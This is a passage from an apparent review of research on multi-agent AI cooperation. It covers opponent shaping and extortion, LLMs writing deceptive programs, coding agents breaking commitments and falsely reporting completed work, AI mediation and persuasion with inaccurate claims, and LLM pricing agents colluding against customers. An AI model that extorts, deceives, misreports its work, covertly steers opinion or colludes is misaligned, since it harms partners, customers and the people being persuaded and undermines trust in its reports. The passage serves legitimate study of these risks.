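| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If Row cares only about its own payoff, it will choose an m just over 0.5. Column still gains, getting 1.5 instead of 1, but Row takes 3 of the 3.5 points that cooperation created. This is much like the extortion that Press and Dyson derived mathematically, and here the joint payoff and exploitation rise together.

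LOLA looks ahead only a step or so, requires information about how its partner learns, and assumes that the partner isn't trying to shape it in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu et al., 2022) introduces a method, M-FOS, that removes these restrictions. M-FOS treats each repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game, the partner learns and M-FOS chooses its behaviour for the next one. It trains by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over the partner's entire learning process, so it can give up points early on if this leads the partner to learn behaviour that earns M-FOS more later.

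Against ordinary learners, M-FOS found an extortion strategy on its own, which the researchers believed no method had done before. Against a copy of itself, with the same goal, it reached outcomes that were best for both. An ordinary learner accepts any terms that make cooperation slightly better for it than defection. An agent that also shapes its partner's learning can respond to bad terms by making cooperation unprofitable for the agent that offered them, so neither can maintain an unequal split.

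Later research examined what kind of training leads to each outcome. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans et al., 2024) explained how agents that are aware of each other's learning come to cooperate. Such agents learn to extort ordinary learners, and when they meet each other, the mutual pressure leads them to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis et al., 2026) found the same mechanism without building in any assumption about how partners learn. Agents trained against a varied mix of partners learned to adapt within a single game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, and the resulting mutual pressure led to cooperation.

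So in these experiments the ability to extort was a step toward cooperation. A developer who released such agents among less capable ones could expect extortion, even if the agents had cooperated perfectly with each other in the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation counts opponent shaping among the dual-use capabilities for related reasons, and warns in its course that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with people's, would be much more dangerous if it could strongly influence others.

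### Agents that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can use the kind of commitment Tennenholtz described, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. They measured how well leading models could predict and classify a program's behavior, then had models write programs to play against each other. In some experiments, the same two agents met repeatedly and could revise their programs. Others compared how well different strategies would spread in a population.

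The models wrote some programs that cooperated, some that simply maximised their own payoff, and some that deceived. They also adapted their programs in response to what they had read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner concluded that such games are a workable setting for studying cooperation and steering agents towards it.

Deceptive programs matter because the theory assumes that reading a program reveals what it will do. Suppose a program contains a long fairness check with reassuring comments, and a short line near the end that makes it defect after the eighth round. A careful reader will find the line, but one that relies on the comments will cooperate and lose. Openness thus helps the agents that read best and may give weaker readers false confidence. Agents can also test a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before relying on it, which offers some protection that a spoken promise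 doesn't.

### Working together on code

Agents that share a goal may still fail to cooperate when they can't see each other's work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working on its own copy and exchanging messages with the other. The features were compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping parts of the code. A pair succeeded only if the researchers could merge their work and both features passed their tests.

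Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs alone. Across all five models, pairs had on average a 30% lower success rate. The gap was smaller for weaker models because they also did badly alone. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, though some of this fall is to be expected, since more features had to fit together.

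Messages between agents significantly reduced conflicts between their edits for four of the five models, but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. Agents spent as much as 20% of their actions on messages. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. In one case, two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the result failed.

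Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures and sorted them by cause. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its plan and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were communication failures, such as unanswered questions.

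None of these agents had a reason to lie, so the broken promises look like incompetence. Deception would have the same effect on a partner who trusts the promise, and counting broken promises doesn't distinguish the two. The remedies that Khatua and colleagues suggest would help in both cases. An agent could paste its code into a message, or agree with its partner on exactly where their work will connect, so that the partner doesn't have to depend on a promise. These are small versions of the commitments that program equilibrium relies on, and they seem hard to use for threats.

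The researchers also saw pairs divide roles, share out lines of code or settle on one of two plans without being told to. This was rare and appeared mostly in successful runs. They attribute the failures partly to training. Developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify, because users may try to mislead them, and this makes it hard for them to believe a partner whose work they can't see. If so, making agents more trusting would help them work together but also make them easier to deceive.

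CooperBench tested models from 2025, which newer models have since replaced. Its results are good evidence that strong individual skill didn't automatically bring cooperative skill in those systems, but weak evidence about what current agents can do.

### Reasoning models and repeated games

Experiments give mixed results on whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, cooperate better than ordinary models. In a public goods game, everyone can pay into a common pot that grows and is shared equally, so each player gains by letting the others pay. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often failed to sustain cooperation in this game, while some ordinary models succeeded. *SODE* (2026) finds that ordinary models often went along passively with others in ways that left them open to exploitation, and that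 reasoning models tended to pursue short-term gains that undermined stable cooperation.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, found newer reasoning models better at telling good partners from bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each played 180 games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 20 rounds per game. The models first learned whether their partner had a reputation for cooperating, a reputation for competing, or no known reputation. The partner was a script that followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, and it also showed a face that expressed emotion after each round.

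| Partner | Share of rounds in which the models cooperated |
|---|---|
| Generous strategy | 91.2% |
| Extortionate strategy | 17.7% |
| Good reputation | 61.9% |
| Bad reputation | 41.5% |

The models mostly refused to be extorted. In an earlier study with the same design, people also responded more to a partner's strategy than to its reputation, though far less strongly than these models did. Reputation still shifted cooperation by 20 percentage points. An agent that can fake a good reputation could therefore get cooperation it hasn't earned, at least until its behaviour reveals the deception.

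The models also differed in how they treated a generous partner in the last round, when defecting has no consequences. Claude always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation but not always otherwise. In this game mutual cooperation paid 5 each, and defecting against a cooperator paid 7 and left the other with 2. Over 20 rounds of otherwise full cooperation, defecting at the end gives the defector 102 instead of 100 and the partner 97. The loss is small, but someone who knows which model they are facing can plan around it, by defecting first against GPT-5.2 or exploiting Claude in the final round. (Both would gain 2 if the other didn't expect it.)

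Another test used the harmony game, in which cooperating is best for a player whatever the other does, to check whether models understood the game at all. Older, non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60% of the time, sometimes because they tried to match a partner who had defected. The reasoning models cooperated every time. They thus avoided a mistake that had hurt both players, but GPT-5.2 was also more opportunistic at the end of the game. De Melo and colleagues caution that the newer models also differ from the older ones in training data and scale, so reasoning may not be the cause.

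### What small games leave out

The partners in de Melo and colleagues' experiment never changed their strategies, so the experiment shows that models resist extortion, but not whether resisting gets them better terms. An extorter that learns, like M-FOS, might discover exactly how much extortion each model will tolerate. The models' stated reasons are also uncertain evidence, since they may not reflect how the models made their choices.

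Researchers also decide in advance how much an agent can gain by lying. A poker player has to bluff to do well, and an agent in CooperBench gains nothing from deceit, so the rate of deception in either is weak evidence of how often agents would deceive people at work. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a problem because textbooks discuss it so often that a model may recognise it and recall the standard advice. Nearly all of these games, like the payoff tables, leave out effects on anyone who isn't playing.

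Finally, the rules usually tell the agents what each outcome is worth. In a real negotiation, an agent has to find out what the other side wants, what it would accept and whether their interests conflict. Much of this information comes from the other side, which may gain by misleading the agent.

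## Experiments on AI mediation and persuasion with human participants

An AI system has to find words that people will accept, whether it is helping them agree or trying to change their minds. Mediators and manipulators both need this skill, and researchers have tested AI systems in both roles, though seldom in the same experiment.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members wrote their opinions privately, without talking to each other, and the machine used these to write a statement that it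 predicted the whole group would endorse.

The machine consists of two language models. The first writes many candidate statements, and the second predicts how each member would rank them. The machine then runs a simulated election on the predicted rankings, using a voting rule that stops near-duplicates from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five members would accept any of three almost identical statements, but each has a different favourite. The other two members prefer a fourth statement. If only first choices counted, the fourth would win with two votes, although most of the group likes it least.

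The members then rank the machine's statements and criticise the winner in private, and the machine writes new versions in response. Members preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs who couldn't revise their statements. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for their greater length. Outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions.

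Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the share of members on one side of a question from the share on the other. A three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60, so a higher score means less division. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average, which is about the effect of one person changing sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

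Groups that only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change, so the mediation did more than expose people to other views. But an AI may not be necessary for groups to converge, since an exploratory analysis found that they also did so when they preferred the human mediator's statement.

The machine gave minority opinions a weight of 29% in its first statements, matching the minority's average share of divided groups, and 36% in its revised statements. People's views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

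Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. On five of nine questions, they found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For instance, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Either good deliberation or a slant in the machine's statements could explain this pattern. They found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the way groups moved, but a test with 200 people could miss a small effect.

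### Criticisms and later tests of AI mediators

Critics have mostly questioned the machine's goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts Volpe's 2025 argument that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to treating democratic problems as technical ones, which they think takes the politics out of them. Another, more practical worry is that maximising endorsement favours vague statements. For example, almost everyone could endorse the statement that care for the elderly should be affordable and humane, but it doesn't settle who will pay.

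In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the machine's developers describe the more modest aim of finding "common ground", by which they mean propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. Finding it can show a group exactly where its members disagree before they vote or negotiate.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in a simulated dispute between an online buyer and seller. The 164 participants played the seller, and an AI played a buyer who thought the seller had sent the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator, and some had no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the novices did and suggested more trade-offs.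 There was weaker evidence that they helped the two sides find deals that were better for both.

Such deals were possible in this experiment because the buyer and seller had different priorities. Out of 100 points, the buyer valued a full refund at 57 and keeping its own review online at 14. The average seller valued avoiding a refund at 38.9 and getting the buyer's review removed at 30.3. Suppose the two are about to agree on half a refund and leave the buyer's review up. Both would do better if the buyer instead got a full refund and removed the review, because the buyer would gain 28.5 points and lose 14, while the seller would lose about 19.5 and gain 30.3.

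The mediators could see both sides' preferences, and this information would be just as useful to an agent working only for the buyer. Such an agent could offer to remove the buyer's review in return for a full refund, an apology and the removal of the seller's review. The buyer would then get 86 points and the seller 30.3, which is still better for the seller than walking away with nothing.

#### When help with talking changes the result

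*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that a mediator can influence a decision without being asked to. In two studies with 879 people in total, groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide a budget between charities, and their choices determined where $7,200 of real money went. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, though groups without one already agreed so closely that there was little room to improve.

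The facilitators did change where the money went. With a facilitator that followed a list of principles for good discussion, the Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points smaller than in groups without a facilitator. With one that mainly summarised, it was 3.8 points smaller. The researchers concluded from the transcripts that facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made those proposals seem more important. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the members' shares of the conversation were no more equal.

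People can also dislike having an AI speak for them. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups with senior and junior members. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also reworded and posted their private objections, they felt less ownership of what it wrote, and the results suggest this can make people feel less safe speaking up. The Habermas Machine rewords everyone's opinions, so members of a minority may not feel heard even if it gives their views proper weight.

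Two other approaches leave people to speak for themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Revel (2026) had people think through an issue with a chatbot that was told not to steer them, then discuss it in small groups. Across 391 groups, this raised the quality of discussion by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the benefit was greatest where members disagreed. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a political argument an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy.

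Governments have mostly used AI for simpler tasks. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) covers cases in 22 countries, and the most common uses were analysing citizens' submissions, answering their questions and translating. In a trial in the London borough of Camden, more than 1,200 residents said what mattered to them in adult social care, and 41 of them then discussed it online. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an interim account from the think tank running the trial, reports that participants greatly valued seeing each other, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed for users who never meet.

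### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In experiments on persuasion, the researchers choose a position and the AI argues for it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants then rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100. The average effect was 9.4 points, measured against people who had no such conversation.

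Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same estimated size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently in the final stages. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point. The most effective instruction, to use plenty of facts and evidence, added 2.3 points compared with only telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

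Models told to focus on information also made more false claims. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims accurate, but this instruction lowered the share for the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all set-ups. Someone talking to one of the most persuasive systems would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also more than three times as many accurate ones.

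When one model was told to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. This suggests that the inaccurate claims aren't what persuades people. If so, requiring a model to be truthful might not make it much less persuasive.

#### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled people are. Participants had a written conversation about a British policy without knowing whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion, and how many points further the AI systems moved it.

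| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Many later spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Its messages then averaged 55 words instead of 294, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from the volume of information it provided.

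The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had talked about something unrelated, those who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of these effects didn't last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants got a new bonus after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Participants were also paid to take part, and those in the opinion experiments spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation, which few people would do with an unsolicited chatbot.

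### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also be beneficial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the model's claims as true.

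The dialogues might have worked because people trusted the machine, because it was polite, or because it could respond to their particular evidence. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that its persuasiveness depended on facts and evidence. This agrees with the finding that the number of claims predicts how persuasive a conversation is.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o could increase belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it could reduce it, depending on which side the researchers told it to argue. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, so the instruction limited the harmful use without taking away the model's ability to argue.

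### What separates mediation from manipulation

Mediation and persuasion systems differ in whose goal they serve. Tessler said of the Habermas Machine, "It was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator" (quoted in an article that the blog Equality by Lot reposted in 2024 as *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*). Yet the 2025 persuasion study used a very similar method. Its system wrote at least 12 possible replies, a second model predicted how far each would move the person's opinion, and the system sent the one predicted to move it most. The Habermas Machine also writes candidates and predicts how people will react to them. A developer could turn it into a persuader mainly by changing what it predicts.

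A smaller change might be harder to notice. Suppose two statements about the voting age have the same predicted support, but one leans slightly towards lowering it. A government that wanted a lower voting age could have the machine always show the group the slanted statement. The members would still rank statements and criticise the winner, but they would never see the alternatives. A slant can also be unintentional. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models lean systematically in one direction when drafting or improving texts on contested topics, and its simulations suggest that social networks can amplify this.

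Users of the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm had written the statements, while participants in the 2026 persuasion experiments agreed to take part in a study but didn't know whether they were talking to a person. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI matters because it lets them refuse, but it may not protect those who continue, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

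Recognising false claims would help people more, but in the same experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no connection with whether participants felt it had lied. Like the investor who misjudges how many advisers are honest, these participants couldn't tell when to ignore what they heard, so most of the responsibility for accuracy falls on whoever builds and runs the system. An accurate system can still manipulate people by choosing which facts to mention, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so it can repeat its users' mistakes.

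The effects are less clear when all sides have the tool. If coercive skill cancels out, as the argument goes, two equally persuasive campaigns should leave opinion roughly where it was. The persuasion experiments don't test this, because each participant heard only one side. Even if the campaigns did cancel out, people would still have to sort through false claims from both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access could also give power to the companies that supply the systems, since those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich one.

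### Both skills in the same model

To find out how far mediation and manipulation can be separated, researchers would need to measure both in the same model. None of these experiments does so directly. Parisi and colleagues come closest, since they measured how facilitators affected both agreement and the division of the money. But they didn't ask any facilitator to steer, so the effect they found was accidental and doesn't show how well the models could manipulate a group if instructed to. The facilitators also failed to increase agreement, so we can't tell whether a better mediator would have steered more. Costello and colleagues had one model argue for and against conspiracy theories, but both tasks tested persuasion, not mediation.

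Some indirect evidence suggests that mediation and persuasion are different skills. A mediator has to know what each person will accept, but knowing about the person added little to persuasion in the 2025 study. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related claim in its title, though its experiment with OpenAI's o3 and human targets kept only 184 of 413 trials. The AI's advantage over expert persuaders also depended on writing a lot quickly, while the Habermas Machine's statements averaged about 126 words. Limiting length and speed might therefore weaken a persuader more than a mediator, although the AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters under such limits.

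To test directly whether better mediators are also better manipulators, researchers could train several versions of a model to improve at mediation, then give each version two tasks. In one, it would help a group reach an agreement that its members still endorsed a month later. In the other, it would try to move similar groups towards an outcome chosen in advance, without their noticing. If training improved the first score and left the second unchanged, developers could advance mediation with less worry about manipulation, a risk for which some laboratories set thresholds. If both scores rose, safety would depend on controlling how people use the model. Because the test would involve manipulating people, researchers would need participants' consent to some deception and would have to explain it to them afterwards.

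## Experiments on collusion among AI agents in simulated settings

In a simulated market, the agents are sellers, and the model also includes their customers, some of the people whom most games leave out. Researchers can therefore calculate how much the sellers' cooperation costs the customers.

### How a simulated market works

Many of these experiments use the same market, which makes very different AI systems easier to compare. It comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a study by four economists. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every round both firms set a price at the same time, and each customer buys from one of them or buys nothing. With 100 potential customers, the number who buy from firm 1 is

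q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. The 2 is the quality of each product, and the 0.25 describes how different the products seem to customers. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing.

When both firms charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92. The last column shows what happens if one firm undercuts the other at the monopoly price:

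| | Both charge 1.47 | Both charge 1.92 | One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per firm | 22.3 | 33.8 | about 41 and 20 |
| Customers who buy | 94 | 73 | 84 |
| Customers' gain | 72 | 33 | 46 |

At the monopoly price, the firms together earn about 23 more than at the competitive price, and customers are about 39 worse off. But each firm would rather undercut than keep to the high price, so the market is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

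Calvano and colleagues place each result on an index that compares the firms' average profit with the two benchmarks:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means a perfect cartel. In this market, a profit of 28 per firm gives an index of about 0.5. The index measures how high profits are, not how the firms kept them high.

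### Q-learning programs and their punishments

Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set the prices. A Q-learning program learns by trial and error, keeping a table with a score for each action in each situation. The score estimates the total profit that will follow from the action, with later profits counting for less. The programs could choose among 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 scores per program.

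After each round a program updates one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate and δ is again the weight on the next round's profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old score is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best score in the new situation is 6. The new score is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 5.7) = 5.15, so the program becomes a little more likely to repeat that price. It usually picks the price with the highest score. Sometimes it picks one at random to find out what happens, but it does so less often over time.

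The programs knew nothing about the market at the start, couldn't send messages, and weren't instructed to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, and normally ended a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. The average index was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings, and 0.85 in the one they examined most closely.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers waited until a pair of programs had settled on their prices, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and watched how the other responded. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both then returned to the old price, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced that program's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

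After a small forced price cut, both programs went below the cut price before recovering, so the recovery is hard to dismiss as a system drifting back to where it started. No pair learned grim trigger, a strategy that would have turned the first random price cut into a lasting price war.

High prices also mostly disappeared when theory predicts they should. Collusion requires firms to value future profits, and the index fell to 0.16 when the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35. Programs with no memory of past prices, which can't punish price cuts, priced close to the competitive level. Adding firms reduced collusion but didn't eliminate it, with the index at 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

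### Skilled collusion or a failure to learn?

Some economists doubt that such programs collude at all and think they never learn that undercutting is profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), reviewing earlier work, explains how this can happen to identical programs that experiment in a fixed pattern, because both always try the same price in the same round. In the market above, if both firms drop their price from 1.92 to 1.66 together, each firm's profit falls from 33.8 to about 29, so its program learns that cutting prices is unprofitable, even though either firm would have made 41 by cutting alone.

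*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration, whereas others had attributed them to the programs' sophistication. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a related result by Asker and colleagues, who traced high prices to Q-learning updating only the score of the action it has just taken. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion.

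Researchers now distinguish genuine collusion, in which punishment and reward keep prices high, from spurious collusion, in which pricing programs have failed to find a profitable price cut. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) replied that their critics' programs explored mechanically while their own explored at random, and that random exploration does produce genuine collusion. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accepted that programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible, and set out to identify when each kind arises.

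Their original experiment probably contains the best evidence for their side. In about half of the sessions in the setting they examined most closely, each program was playing the best possible response to the other, and on average the programs fell only about 0.2% short of the profit they could have made. Programs that had overlooked a profitable price cut would have fallen further short. But *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning programs that stop experimenting can lock in high prices without any punishment, and gives a minimum probability that they will, so both kinds of collusion exist.

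Customers pay the same whether collusion is spurious or genuine, but the distinction matters for judging cooperative skill. Spurious collusion is a mistake that more capable sellers should stop making. Genuine collusion relies on retaliating and then forgiving, which two countries might also do to maintain an arms treaty.

#### Could it happen outside the simulation?

The obvious practical problem is that the programs learn slowly. At mid-range settings they needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or about eight years at one round every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulator instead, and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) points out that programs trained this way can experiment without lowering their measured profits. But what they learn there may not transfer. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the index dropped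 from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, adds that there is little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in commercial pricing. The Q-learning experiments are therefore best read as evidence that genuine collusion can emerge without anyone intending it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would.

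### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid some of these obstacles. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), firms can use them without costly training for a particular market and can instruct them in ordinary language.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a GPT-4 agent set each firm's prices in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent saw up to 100 past rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself the round before. It didn't know the demand formula or that its competitor was a machine, and the two agents could influence each other only through their prices.

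The researchers tested two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and neither of which mentioned collusion. One told agents not to do anything that undermines profitability, and the other reminded them that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each, both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents reminded about undercutting earned 28.6 per firm on average, an index of about 0.55, while the other agents earned close to the full monopoly profit and sometimes priced even higher than a monopolist would.

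The agents already knew what the reminder told them. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting sells more, those with either wording said yes 20 times out of 20. But the wording changed what the agents wrote about. Those with the profit wording wrote more about keeping prices steady and avoiding price wars, while those with the undercutting wording wrote more about experimenting and underselling the competitor.

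To check that these notes affected the prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. This is a stronger test than trusting a model's stated reasons. The researchers admit that it is flawed because they also had to erase the agent's other notes.

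The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. With the profit wording, when a competitor's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent's price was about 0.01 lower in the next. With the undercutting wording, it was about 0.002 lower. Q-learning programs, by comparison, responded to a price cut with a 13% cut of their own. The expectation of a price war may have done more than actual retaliation to keep GPT-4's prices high.

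#### When collusion between language models breaks down

Fish and colleagues found that telling agents to care less about the future barely changed their prices, although it ought to weaken a cartel. When they added to the wording about undercutting that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689, and the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) instead gave language models a specific discount factor and found that prices rose with patience, from the competitive level for impatient agents to above it for patient ones. A vague preference for earlier profits may be too weak an instruction to change pricing.

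The same paper reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. A language model paired with a Q-learning program didn't sustain collusion within 1,000 rounds. According to the paper, this was because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the price patterns the language model used to try to establish cooperation.

Mixed instructions also weakened collusion but didn't end it. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit wording and the other the undercutting wording, both still priced above the competitive level, but the firm with the undercutting wording earned more. The profit wording was more profitable only when both firms used it, so a merchant who notices this has a reason to switch, which would lower prices for everyone.

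### Auctions and divided markets

Buyers, like sellers, can collude. In a first-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. If two bidders both value an item at 100 and one bids 80, the other can win with 81, so competition pushes both bids up to about 100 and neither makes a profit. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 play both bidders in 300 consecutive auctions per run. They again tested two prompt wordings, with 12 runs of each.

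AI bidders reminded that higher bids are more likely to win bid roughly the item's full value and earned 0.6% of that value per round. Those reminded that lower bids mean higher profits when they win often bid well below the value and earned 11.5%. If each bidder in this second group won half the time, the seller received about 77 for an item worth 100. Both reminders are true, and a firm could easily write either one without thinking about competition law.

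Agents can also collude without matching prices, by dividing a market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put language models in a market with several products, where firms choose how much of each to sell, and the agents divided the market. This is profitable because a firm without competitors can sell less at a higher price. Suppose there are two firms and two products, each product with the demand P = 1 − Q and no production costs. If both firms sell both products, each sells a third of a unit of each at a price of 1/3 and earns 0.222 in total. If each firm sells a different product, the price is 0.5 and each earns 0.25. Together the firms gain about 0.056, and customers lose about 0.194.

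From the outside, a divided market can look like healthy specialisation. If each firm is better than the other at making the product it sells, customers may gain from the same arrangement. An auditor would have to know the firms' costs to tell the difference.

### Private messages and audits

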